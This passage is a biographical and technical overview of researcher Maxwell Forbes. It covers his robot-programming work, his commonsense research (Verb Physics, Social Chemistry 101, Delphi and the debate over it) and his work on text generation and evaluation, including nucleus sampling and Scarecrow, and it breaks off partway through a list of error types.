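# Maxwell Forbes: career, research on commonsense and writing about science

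## Education, research posts and later work

Maxwell (Max) Forbes is a computer scientist in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that works on getting machines to handle human language. He took his doctorate at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle under Yejin Choi. Much of his research there dealt with commonsense knowledge, meaning everyday knowledge that people share and seldom state: that a house is bigger than a person, for instance, or that a roommate who runs the blender at 5am is being rude. Afterwards he founded a small game studio, and by March 2026 he had a job at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models. (A language model is a program that learns from text to predict which words come next or are missing.)

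He started out in robotics, though, as an undergraduate at UW. His site doesn't name the university, but on it he thanks three graduate students who mentored him at the time, Mike Chung, Kenton Lee and Yoav Artzi. On 30 September 2015, in *Max Joins UW CSE PhD Program*, the robotics group he had worked in, the HCR Lab, called him "our undergraduate researcher extraordinaire" and announced that he would continue at the university as a PhD student with Choi. Between his first degree and the doctorate, however, he worked as a software engineer at Google, as Forbes (2025) mentions in *Your Advisor Has Five Impossible Jobs* without giving dates.

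### Teaching robots by showing and telling

Forbes's robotics papers date from 2014 and 2015, except for a 2018 paper on communication between people and robots, with Rosario Scalise as first author. He wrote the main early ones with Maya Cakmak and Rajesh Rao of UW's computer science faculty, and Luke Zettlemoyer joined them for work on language. They worked on programming by demonstration, in which a person shows the robot what to do instead of writing code. Usually the person moves the robot's arms through the task and saves a series of positions, each relative to some object on the table. This is intuitive, but a robot needs many demonstrations before it can handle new arrangements of objects, and few people will sit through dozens. The person also has to be in the room and physically able to move the arms. The group tried crowdsourcing (collecting data or judgments from many paid workers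 online) to make up for the shortage of demonstrations, and spoken commands so that people would not have to move the arms by hand.

Chung led the first crowdsourcing study, *Accelerating Imitation Learning through Crowdsourcing*, with Forbes and other colleagues. They had a robot arm called Gambit build flat pictures of things like turtles and houses out of coloured blocks. A person first builds an object, such as a tree, and names its parts. The system then posts small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where strangers make their own trees by clicking squares on a nine-by-nine grid. From their answers, the system learns which patterns of blocks go with which part names, and which parts go with which objects, so it can work out what the person was trying to build. It then searches the crowd's designs for one that the arm can build.

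To help the system choose among designs, Chung and colleagues scored a design as harder the more blocks it had and the closer those blocks lay to the edge of the table, where the arm was less precise. The easiest designs were poor likenesses, so they tried two combined scores. One gave equal weight to difficulty and to crowd workers' ratings of the design. The other gave a quarter of the weight to difficulty and the rest to how closely the design matched the person's own. In their worked example, the arm failed to build the person's tree but succeeded with a tree from the crowd, which the person had picked from three candidates.

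With 100 crowd designs for each of eight objects, the robot could find versions that were easier to build than those from local volunteers. Its ability to name all four parts of an object only began to level off at around 800 examples, far more than one user would supply. The evidence that people liked the results is weaker. Eleven participants rated the three ways of choosing designs, and their preferences ran in the expected direction, but the differences were not statistically significant. The group also had no quality control, and some workers submitted the same design from several accounts. UW CSE's *Ask the crowd* (2014) publicised the study that June, and *Popular Science* and *IEEE Spectrum* also covered it.

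Forbes led the follow-up, *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Crowdsourced Action Fixes* (Forbes, Chung and colleagues, 2014), in which the user gave a single demonstration. The robot then searched for situations in which the action would fail, and crowd workers repaired the action for those situations by adjusting a picture of it on screen. This takes less of the workers' time than collecting hundreds of new examples, because they work only on the failures. However, the 31 workers in the study were local, and the group presented the study as preparation for a real deployment.

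The speech work began with a 2014 workshop paper, *Programming by Demonstration with Situated Semantic Parsing*, in which Artzi, Forbes and colleagues objected that existing voice interfaces relied on rigid lists of commands that users had to learn. They proposed a parser (a program that turns a sentence into a structured command) that would use both the robot's state and the user's words.

Forbes, Rao and colleagues published the full paper, *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Situated Spatial Language Understanding*, in 2015, with Forbes again as first author. They replaced pushing the robot's arms with commands such as "move right hand above red object". They sorted arm movements by whether they depended on an object and whether they had a destination or only a direction. This gave four basic movements, to which they added others such as picking up, placing and opening the gripper.

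To interpret a sentence, the system lists every command possible at that moment and picks the one with the highest value of P(C | S) × P(L | C, S), where C is the command, S is the state of the world and L is what the user said. P(C | S) measures how plausible the command is before the user speaks. It is lower if the object is out of reach, or if the command is to close a gripper that is already closed. P(L | C, S) measures how well the words fit the command. The system estimates it by generating every sentence it can for each command and counting the words that match, giving some words more weight than others. Because P(C | S) also takes into account which arm and which object came up last, the user can leave a lot out, and an instruction can be as short as "up".

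Forbes and colleagues programmed five tasks in full sentences and again in the shortest wording that worked. In four of them, the short version took fewer than half the words; in the fifth, lifting a large box with both arms, the count fell from 42 to 27. They also timed two tasks against the usual method of moving the robot's arms by hand. Terse commands were faster for stacking two cups, but moving the arms was faster for putting an object in a box, because describing one object in a crowded scene took longer than guiding the gripper to it. They judged the two methods "on par", which seems fair, though everyone in the tests already knew the system well and typed the commands to avoid speech-recognition errors. The parser needed words from a hand-picked vocabulary, the system could handle only three colours, and the robot ignored obstacles when planning its movements, except in the pickup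 routine.

Forbes is still fond of this software. He writes on his site that, unlike all of his later NLP projects, it "actually worked in the real world". A person could walk up to the robot and program it by voice, and the robot would move real objects. He also says that writing a rule-based parser taught him how exhausting it is to cover the variety of ordinary language, and how brittle the result is.

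### The doctorate

Forbes began the PhD in autumn 2015, and his recollections fit the lab's notice. In *How to Get Your Paper Accepted* (2025), he says he was a fourth-year student when he drafted a paper submitted in 2019. In *How to Pick Your PhD School*, he recalls taking two years to publish his first paper as a doctoral student, which came out in 2017.

Forbes also explains in that essay why he chose Choi. He was switching from robotics to NLP and had a lot to catch up on, so he wanted an adviser who could spend a few hours a week with him. At the most prestigious schools, he might get fifteen minutes with a professor before committing to perhaps six years. Choi met him for several hours a week at the start and taught him the basics of statistics, linguistics and graphical models (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another). As she got busier in later years, he needed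 less help.

During his doctorate Forbes held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). He was also a student researcher at Google AI and an intern at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle where Choi led a group on commonsense. He gives no dates for these posts. Neural Naturalist (2019), a system that describes the differences between photographs of birds, very probably came from his time at Google. It is the only paper on his list since 2017 without Choi as an author, and Forbes says that the model is locked inside Google's proprietary software. It is harder to tell which work came from AI2. Forbes mentions the internship in one line and links no project to it, and because Choi worked at both the university and AI2, the boundary between the two may not have mattered much day to day.

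Forbes did most of his research with others. His site lists fifteen papers from 2017 onwards, excluding workshop papers, and he is first author of four and joint first author of a fifth. Ari Holtzman, Jena Hwang and Ronan Le Bras each co-wrote five of the fifteen, Vered Shwartz three and Maarten Sap two. Holtzman's papers with him are mostly about generating text. Hwang, Shwartz and Sap worked with him on Social Chemistry 101, his study of everyday social norms. The 2025 journal paper on Delphi, a system for moral judgments, has eighteen authors, led by Liwei Jiang, and Forbes is ninth.

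By then Forbes was working with undergraduates himself, and he names three: Yao Dou, Jeff Da and Pooja Sethi. Dou led a paper on branching dialogue and shared first authorship with Forbes on Scarecrow, a scheme for marking errors in machine-written text. Da led a paper on misleading edited images. Forbes also did upkeep for the NLP group, including a tool that checked its shared text collections every day and published an index of them.

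He submitted his thesis in 2021, and the university library deposited it on 26 January 2022. The thesis, *From Physical to Social Commonsense* (Forbes, 2021), joins four projects, each with a handmade dataset and accompanying models. Verb Physics and Social Chemistry record commonsense knowledge explicitly, the first about physical objects and the second about people's behaviour. Neural Naturalist and Scarecrow concern producing and judging language, with commonsense in the background. Forbes led or jointly led all four projects, which share an attempt to connect NLP to something beyond text. He closes by urging the field to study communication, not merely language. In *Your Paper Is an Ad*, Forbes (2025) cites his former lab's focus on commonsense reasoning as an example of an academic "brand".

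### A game studio, then Anthropic

Scarecrow appeared at a conference in 2022, but Forbes has not said publicly what job he held that year, if any. In 2023 he founded Least Significant Bit, a self-funded studio in Seattle, to make what he called small software that delights people.

Least Significant Bit's first commercial product was *Talk to Me Human*, a game in which the player talks out loud to computer-controlled characters. Forbes announced it on the programmers' forum Hacker News in a post also titled *Talk to Me Human*, under the username mbforbes. He joked there that a sane person with his degree would have become a professor or made a fortune in industry. The idea came from his research on social norms. When ChatGPT appeared, he was amazed at how well it handled etiquette. He had a prototype in a couple of days and expected to finish the rest in a couple of months, but it took ten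 months and 923.3 hours, roughly a half-time job. The studio's press release, *Talk to Me Human*, is from June 2024, but the forum post was up by early May, so early access must have opened that spring.

In the press release, Forbes presents the game as a reversal of his doctoral goal. He had been trying to get computers to learn basic social commonsense, and the game would "flip the script" by making people prove to computers that they have some. This premise requires a model that can already judge social situations. By his own account, Forbes didn't have to build one. He told the forum that his NLP background left him on "a hilariously level playing field" with everybody else writing prompts.

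Each level puts the player in an awkward situation, such as having missed a friend's birthday party or being caught by the boss leaving work at two in the afternoon. The player answers aloud, software transcribes the answer, and a language model judges how persuasive it was and writes the character's reply, which a synthetic voice reads out. The newsletter writer behind pnote.eu's *Off the rails* inspected the browser version and found that speech recognition ran in the browser, which sent only text to the server. He guessed that a hidden prompt describes the scene and asks whether the friend would feel better after hearing what the player said. Success earns "social currency", which the player needs to get back a confiscated cat. The early-access version had more than 25 levels and cost $4.99.

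Players' reactions were mixed. One forum commenter enjoyed the game but found it a thin layer of language model over a rigid script, with one right answer per scene, and wanted more freedom. Forbes told another commenter that the game worked because of its constraints, which made it harder to cheat and so more rewarding. The newsletter writer found it stressful to think of something to say against the clock. Forbes agreed in a reply on pnote.eu, writing that the game worked at parties but could set off real social anxiety when played alone. Several people wanted to use it to practise social skills. Forbes thought it might help with practice but did not claim it could assess anyone, because off-the-shelf AI at the time missed too much of how people say things.

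A $9.99 Windows version of *Talk to Me Human* followed on the games store Steam on 27 October 2025, according to its listing on the price tracker Deku Deals. The game's Steam description advertises dozens of challenges and recommends taking turns with friends.

That year Forbes was also publishing a series of essays on academic research on his site. In September Alexandra Ciufudean interviewed him for a New_ Public article about personal websites. The article introduced him as a developer who had made a conversation game and a weather app. In a passage that Forbes (2025) reproduces in *New_ Public Interview*, he told her that owning a site gives a person control over its look and feel, and lets them create an atmosphere unlike any platform's.

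On 17 March 2026, Forbes described himself on his site as a Member of Technical Staff on Anthropic's pretraining team, working on evaluations. The description was the same on 13 April. He has not said publicly when he joined the company. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text, and evaluation means measuring how well a model does something, using automatic scores or human judges.

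## From physical to social commonsense

The title of Forbes's thesis joins physical commonsense, which covers objects and what people can do with them, and social commonsense, which covers how people behave and what they expect of one another. Both are hard for a computer to learn from text because people rarely write down what everyone knows, which NLP researchers call reporting bias. Even an enormous collection of text may contain very few sentences stating that houses are bigger than people.

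Forbes first tried to get around reporting bias by looking for indirect clues in text. When he turned to social norms, the often unspoken rules about which behaviour is acceptable, he and his colleagues paid people to write the rules down.

### Physical knowledge from verbs

In *Verb Physics* (2017), Forbes and Choi started from sentences like "Tyler entered his house". Nobody needs to add that the house is bigger than Tyler, because he couldn't have entered it otherwise. So "x entered y" normally implies that x is smaller than y. A system given this rule can infer from a sentence about a farmer entering a barn that barns are bigger than farmers. It can also infer the rule itself from many sentences in which people enter houses and barns, if it already has the information that people are smaller than both.

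Forbes and Choi did this for five dimensions: size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed. On each one, the first thing can be greater than, less than, or about the same as the second. One verb can imply several relations. For example, someone who throws a ball is bigger and heavier than the ball, but slower.

To combine the clues, they used a factor graph, which is a network of unknown quantities joined by "factors". Each factor is a small function that scores how well particular values of the unknowns fit together. Some of the unknowns here are about verbs (does "x entered y" imply that x is smaller?) and others are about pairs of objects (is a person smaller than a house?). Where people in the text often enter houses, a factor joins those two unknowns and gives a higher score when their answers agree. Other factors join similar verbs or similar objects, so evidence about one can help with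 another. The probability of a whole set of answers is proportional to the product of all the scores:

P(answers) ∝ f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

An algorithm called belief propagation then passes estimates back and forth along the connections, so a confident guess about houses can change an uncertain one about "enter". Forbes wrote a small Python library for this because he couldn't find one that was easy to use.

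The system also needed a small starting set of answers from crowd workers, so it did not learn everything from text. Forbes and Choi found that the results improved when the system worked out what the verbs imply and how the objects compare at the same time. The approach depends on people using verbs literally, though, and a person can also "enter" a competition, which has no physical size.

### What language models had picked up by 2019

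Language models offered another possible way around reporting bias. Systems such as Google's BERT had trained on billions of words and might have absorbed physical commonsense from them. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested this in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* by separating an object's properties from its affordances, the actions people take with it. For example, people wear boots, lace them up and kick them off. People also reason between the two. If someone plugs in a robot, the robot uses electricity, and if something shatters, it was rigid.

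They built two datasets with crowd workers. For the first, workers saw only the names of 514 objects and judged whether each had each of 50 properties, such as being squishy or expensive. For the second, workers judged the same properties for 1,024 objects in 220 photographs, and also picked the actions that came to mind for each object. Three workers answered each question, for a total of more than 200,000 judgments. The group then trained BERT and three older ways of representing words on some of this data, and tested them on objects held back from training. Each test question was a yes-or-no decision about whether two things go together.

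The table gives F1 scores for the photographed objects. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model wrongly predicts yes or misses a true yes. Forbes and colleagues calculated a score for each property or action and then averaged the scores, so rare properties and actions count as much as common ones.

| Does this go together? | Coin flip | BERT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
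| Object and action | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Action and property | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

BERT did fairly well when the question named an object, since text often mentions objects alongside their uses and characteristics. When it had to infer a property from an action, it did no better than chance. It predicted most properties perfectly or missed them altogether. It was best at functional properties, such as being used for cooking, and generally worse at perceptual ones, such as smoothness.

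The gap between BERT and people is less clear than it looks in the table. When all the action-and-property decisions are pooled, BERT scores 0.37 and the human 0.40. The human figures also come from one expert, who answered 50 questions per task without seeing the photographs.

Forbes and colleagues concluded that the models learned only associations that people had explicitly written down. They also argued that "only new designs—not more data" would give models this skill, because BERT did no better on words that were common in text than on rare ones. That seems like weak evidence for a claim about what more training could do, and the prediction now looks wrong. Later language models mostly kept BERT's basic architecture and trained on far more text, and current ones can easily infer that a thing you plug in uses electricity.

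### Collecting rules of thumb

Social norms are harder to infer from text than sizes are. Nobody can enter a house that is too small for them, so in nearly every literal use of "enter", whatever enters is smaller than what it enters. But people break social norms all the time. A sentence saying that someone ran a blender at 5am looks much like one saying that they ran it at noon, and neither has to hint at disapproval. Norms also conflict, and people disagree about them. In his thesis, Forbes argues for handcrafted datasets because they let researchers study problems that are hard to study by scraping the web alone.

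For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from the web and asked people what norms applied to them. About 32,000 were titles of posts on Reddit's confessions forum, and another 30,000 came from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 30,000 more from a collection of short everyday stories and 12,000 from headlines in the Dear Abby advice column. The situations range from dramatic to minor, such as someone pretending to hate pickles so that their partner can have them all.

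Crowd workers then wrote between one and five rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, and it had to make sense without the situation. "Boats are expensive" fails because it judges no action, while "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" passes. Rules also could not be too specific. "It is rude be selfish" [sic] was general enough, but a rule about sharing your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother was not. The workers produced 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them unique.

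Forbes and colleagues illustrate the scheme with situations such as "Punching a friend who stole from me", which leads to four rules: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal from others, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want to take revenge. The rules about injury and revenge apply to the narrator, and the other two to the friend. The dataset therefore keeps both a rule against the narrator's punch and one that excuses the desire behind it.

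Next, a worker breaks each rule down along 12 dimensions. For the first rule, the worker separates the action, "injuring a person", from the judgment, "it is unacceptable", and marks the narrator as the person who should follow it. The worker also records whether that person is actually doing the action in the situation, since many rules are about things that only might happen. For example, if someone doesn't tip the bartender at a club, going to the club is explicit, paying for drinks is probable, and going clubbing every day is hypothetical.

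The other labels describe what people expect. The worker decides whether the rule is about morality, social convention, practical advice or just how things are, and whether the action is something a person does or something that happens to them. The worker also marks any of five "moral foundations" from social psychology that apply: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Other labels cover the action's legality, the cultural pressure for or against it, how good or bad it is according to the rule, and how many people would probably agree with the rule. Workers had to record the rule's judgment even if they thought it was wrong, but they could use the agreement label to mark it as a fringe view. Some rules went to several workers, which brought the total to 365,000 breakdowns and more than 4.5 million separate annotations.

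With this data, Forbes and colleagues trained several existing language models to write rules for situations they had not seen. In the easier test, a model chose its own labels and then wrote a rule to match. In the harder one, it was given labels from a human worker and had to write a rule that fitted them.

The models were good at writing rules that applied to the situation. On a scale from 1 to 3, people gave the rules from Google's T5 an average of 2.77 for relevance in the harder test, against 1.20 for rules picked at random. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 2.65, but only 1.35 without its earlier training on ordinary text, so training on the rules of thumb alone was not enough.

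The models were less successful at following the labels. GPT-2 was the most consistent, but its F1 scores ranged from 0.28, for whether the person was really doing the action, to 0.90, for whether the action was under their control. Some of the higher scores also mean little. GPT-2 scored 0.74 for legality, but so did rules picked at random, probably because most everyday actions are legal. Its gains over random rules were more convincing for moral judgment (0.51 against 0.27) and cultural pressure (0.42 against 0.21), though it was still far from reliable on either.

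As a demonstration, the group ran the model on 50,000 political headlines. It produced more rules about care and fairness for headlines from left-leaning outlets, and more about loyalty and sanctity for those from right-leaning outlets, which is consistent with earlier psychological research. But the correlations were tiny, all between -0.07 and 0.07.

The 137 workers were also a narrow group, of whom 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues acknowledged that they were describing the norms of English-speaking North America. Even within this group, women and people in cities tended to expect more agreement with a judgment than others did.

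### Moral Stories and Delphi

Other researchers in Choi's circle soon built on the rules of thumb in papers that Forbes co-wrote. Rachel Rudinger led *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020), on defeasible inference, meaning conclusions that people reasonably draw but may drop when they learn more. Denis Emelin, working with Le Bras and others, led *Moral Stories* (2020), on how people act on norms when they also want something. The team gave crowd workers norms from Social Chemistry and had them write 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each story has a norm, a situation and a goal, followed by one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each.

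In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie, and the norm is to keep pets on a leash. In the moral version, he walks her on the leash for an hour and she then flops on the floor, while in the immoral version he lets her run free and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. A model given only the action could tell moral from immoral behaviour about 80% of the time, or around 90% when it was also given the norm. Adding the consequence raised this to 99%, but mainly because the workers tended to give good behaviour a happy ending.

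Writing a suitable action was harder. Human raters found that a single model's actions fitted the norm only 66% of the time. Emelin and colleagues raised this to 89% by combining several models, so that predicted consequences could inform the choice of action. The models also followed the norms rather literally. One wrote that James put his dog on a "leech", because of a spelling mistake in the leash norm.

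Delphi put the same material to a much more public use. The system takes a short description of an action and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million of these came from Social Chemistry, the dataset that Forbes had led, after the team used templates to turn its annotations into questions and answers.

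Delphi often handled context well. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labeled ignoring a phone call as rude, but not if the call was from your boss outside working hours. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, its answers matched the crowd's judgment 92.8% of the time.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues compared this with 79.5% for GPT-4 in a later version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They took the difference as a sign that general training does not make a model fully able to predict people's moral judgments. But Delphi, unlike GPT-4, had trained on the same kind of examples. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its instructions included some examples, which suggests that part of the gap came from learning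 how these particular workers answered.

The public could try Delphi online from October 2021, and visitors quickly got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it also rated spending $15 million on your children's Christmas presents as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question. People sent it more than four million queries in all.

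### Can a crowd's average be ethics?

The most thorough criticism concerned the idea of the system more than its embarrassing answers. It first appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the month after the demo. In the published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that such systems are "unsafe at any accuracy".

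Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgments. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average may come very close, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such measurement, and the average of people's judgments mostly reflects the views of the time. Those views can be terrible. Many people once defended slavery, and prejudice against Roma is still common in much of Europe. Talat and colleagues point out that societies change such views through argument and dissent. A model that turns the majority view into a verdict leaves no room for either, which they call "populism without democracy".

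Jiang's team had described Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it models what people think is right rather than what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that producing a moral judgment is always normative, whatever the system's makers intend. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a sociologist can predict that most Americans would find something rude without agreeing with them. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without mentioning whose opinion this is.

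Talat and colleagues also object that nobody is accountable for the verdicts. The crowd workers have no control over what the model does with their answers, and the model can't be held responsible. Some of the training data isn't even about morality. For example, Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice. They think AI safety should be modeled on the seat belt, which protects people without understanding ethics.

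Jiang and colleagues respond to the point about averages by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those patterns, since a whole population can share a prejudice. The team presents Delphi as the first half of this method and agrees that it also needs the second. They also think the problem is too urgent to put off, because AI systems already screen résumés and make other decisions with moral consequences, and regulation and human supervision can't catch everything.

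The 2025 paper also makes more modest claims about what Delphi is. It describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, who were mostly educated and white, and the team released the data without necessarily endorsing its contents. They report that Delphi wrongly labels eating with the left hand in India as normal. They also tested whether its judgments upheld the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 groups of people. The judgments failed to do so in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% of cases where the group was defined by social or economic status, such as poor or homeless people.

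Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding the missing half. For Delphi+, they collected new judgments on questions that the public demo had got wrong, many of them about social justice. The failure rate on human rights then fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi-Hybrid breaks an action into parts. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", it gets separate verdicts on the genocide and the greater good, and adds verdicts from ten fixed moral rules, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the final answer that leaves the fewest contradictions among them.

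These changes partly address the worry about prejudice. The claim that Delphi only describes opinion is harder to defend, because the researchers use it in the same paper to pick the most "morally positive" sentences for a story, which treats its predictions as a standard to follow. The ten rules do not settle the objection about debate either, because the researchers chose them and someone who disagrees with a verdict still cannot contest it.

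## Generating text and judging its quality

Forbes ends his thesis by urging his field to study communication and not only language. He wants it to consider a richer range of groundings, meaning the things outside a text that tie it to the world. A sentence can be good English and still be useless to its reader. It may be false, or repeat what the reader already knows. Researchers can miss this if they look only at the language. To study communication, they have to ask who is reading and what the reader needs the text for.

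### Telling two birds apart

In *Neural Naturalist*, Forbes, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues (2019) wanted a computer to explain the differences between two photographs in everyday words, to help amateurs identify birds. On the website iNaturalist, people post photographs of wildlife and agree on the species, but many species look so alike that casual users struggle to label them, and a few experienced members do much of the sorting. Field guides would help, but only experts can write them. Forbes did this work as an intern at Google.

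They first needed examples of people making such comparisons. Two photographs of the same bird would differ mostly in pose, while two random animals would be too different to need explaining. So the group took photographs of 405 bird species and paired each with twelve others. Two of the twelve were the closest visual matches, as measured by a network that recognises species. The other ten were increasingly distant in the biological classification, with two each from the same species, genus, family, order and class, which covers all birds.

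Annotators then described the differences without naming the species or mentioning the background. After discarding unclear photographs, the group had 3,347 pairs and 16,067 short paragraphs, or about 41,000 sentences. The annotators had no guide to bird anatomy, so they used phrases like "heart-shaped face" and "squat body". They gave finer detail when the birds were more alike.

The model turns each of the two photographs into a grid of numbers that describe its patches. It multiplies the grids together, number by number, and passes the result through six layers of a Transformer (the design behind most language models), which can relate any patch to any other. Another six layers write the description word by word. When the group removed the first six layers, the output had almost no overlap with human descriptions. With those layers in place, multiplying the grids worked slightly better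 than adding or subtracting them.

Judging the descriptions was harder. The usual automatic scores measure how many words and phrases a machine's text shares with human-written ones, and one of these scores, CIDEr-D, was badly misleading. When Forbes and colleagues stopped training at the point where this score peaked, the model wrote some version of "these animals appear exactly the same", the most common description in the training data, for 95% of pairs. A program that wrote only that sentence scored 0.43 on the test photographs, while human descriptions scored 0.42 and the full model scored 0.25.

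They therefore also had people use the descriptions. Each judge saw two photographs in random order with a paragraph about "animal 1" and "animal 2", and had to say which was which or that they couldn't tell. Three people judged each pair, and a decision counted if at least two agreed. The model got 1 point if the decision was right, 0 if they couldn't tell, and -1 if they mixed up the birds. The table shows the average scores, with 20 pairs in each row. The older model is a standard image-captioning design with no comparison layers.

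| Second bird | Older model | Neural Naturalist | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest visual match | -0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Same species | 0.20 | -0.10 | 0.55 |
| Same genus | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Same family | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Same order | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Same class | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

A fluency score from 1 to 5 would not have measured most of this. "These animals appear exactly the same" is fluent, but nobody can use it to sort two photographs, so it scores zero. A fluent description that mixes up the birds loses a point. In his essay on getting papers accepted, Forbes calls this sorting task "a dream human evaluation" because people do an objective task instead of rating a subjective quality.

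By this standard, the model was useful only some of the time. Its best score, 0.55, means right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 11 in 20, and it reached that score only for the most distantly related birds. For the closest matches, where amateurs most need help, it did about as well as guessing. Its lead over the older model is also small. The averages across all 120 pairs are 0.29 and 0.21, and a single pair can change a row's score by 0.10. Sometimes the model invented differences, overlooked a prominent beak or attributed one bird's black head to the other. The test can miss some of these mistakes, since one accurate detail may be enough to sort the photographs even if the rest of the description is wrong.

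Forbes was later third author of *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), a paper on scoring image captions without human-written text to compare them with. The method uses a model trained on 400 million captioned images to measure how well a caption fits its picture. On most tests with plain descriptions of photographs, it agreed with human judges better than earlier scores did, but it was weaker on news captions, which need more context. Researchers still use it, for example on descriptions of traffic scenes in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

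### Why the likeliest words make bad text

The sentence about identical animals was a safe choice because it fitted many pairs of birds reasonably well. Language models have a similar problem when they write freely. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied why this happens and proposed a remedy called nucleus sampling. Holtzman led the work, and Forbes was fourth of the five authors.

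A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A separate rule then picks a token. The simplest rule always picks the most likely one. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. It works tolerably for translation, where the original sentence limits what can come next, but much less well for stories or articles. When the group had GPT-2 continue a news item about unicorns in the Andes, beam search soon got stuck repeating the name of Mexico's national university.

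To see how common such loops were, Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with each method and counted those that ended with the same phrase at least three times. Always taking the most likely token led to a loop in 74% of passages, and beam search did so in 29%. The figure for human writing was 0.28%.

The repetition comes partly from a feedback loop. Each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. This held for most of the phrases tested, even random ones. A rule that always chooses the most probable text therefore can't easily escape the loop.

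People also don't write the most likely words. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and human passages scored 12.4, against 1.5 for text made from the most likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues suspect this is because people avoid stating the obvious, which follows from the principles of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. The same habit leads to reporting bias. Holtzman, Forbes and others had already tried to build Grice's principles into a system in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (2018). They used extra models, each specialising in a different principle, to guide the choice of words, and human judges preferred the results by a large margin.

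Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities avoids the loops but often produces nonsense. With this method, GPT-2 turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." Each unsuitable token is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, so one comes up fairly often. The model then has to continue from the odd word, and the text can drift further off course.

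Nucleus sampling cuts off this long tail of unlikely tokens. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose total reaches a chosen cutoff, p. It then rescales the probabilities in that set so that they sum to one, and draws from them:

new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of the tokens kept

Suppose five words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, and the cutoff is 0.9. The first two add up to only 0.8, so the method also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.9, and drops the last two. It then divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9, which gives about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

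The number of tokens that nucleus sampling keeps varies from step to step. This is its main difference from top-k sampling, an existing method that always keeps the same number. Hundreds of words could follow "She bought a", but very few could follow "the United States of". If one word had a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.9 would keep only that word, while top-k with k set to 3 would also keep two poor ones.

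With nucleus sampling at a cutoff of 0.95, only 0.36% of passages ended in a loop, and the perplexity was 13.1, close to the human figure. The method also scored highest, at 0.97, on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities to test how easily a classifier can tell machine text from human text. Top-k sampling with 640 tokens scored 0.94, so a generous fixed limit did nearly as well. To calculate these scores, the group had to mix some of the discarded tail back in, so the judges rated text slightly different from what either method normally produces.

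Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a mathematical explanation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a true probability above zero, meaning it could come next. This does not make the text correct. In one of the original examples, a nucleus-sampled story about stranded whales drifted to the subject of birds.

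### Asking readers to mark the mistakes

A program can count loops in generated text more easily than it can spot a story that confuses whales with birds. Forbes recalls on his site that while studying this kind of text, he and his colleagues realised that the standard metrics "only told us so much". Human judgment also had limits, because by 2021 crowd workers could no longer reliably tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) used Scarecrow to give workers the more specific task of marking each problem in a paragraph and explaining what was wrong.

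Dou and colleagues drew up the list of error types from linguistic analysis and from mistakes they had seen in machine-written text. They then revised it over several pilot rounds, in which 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs, to find categories that ordinary readers could use after an hour or two of training. They ended up with ten:

- **Language errors:** bad grammar or usage, straying from the prompt, redundancy, self-contradiction and incoherence.
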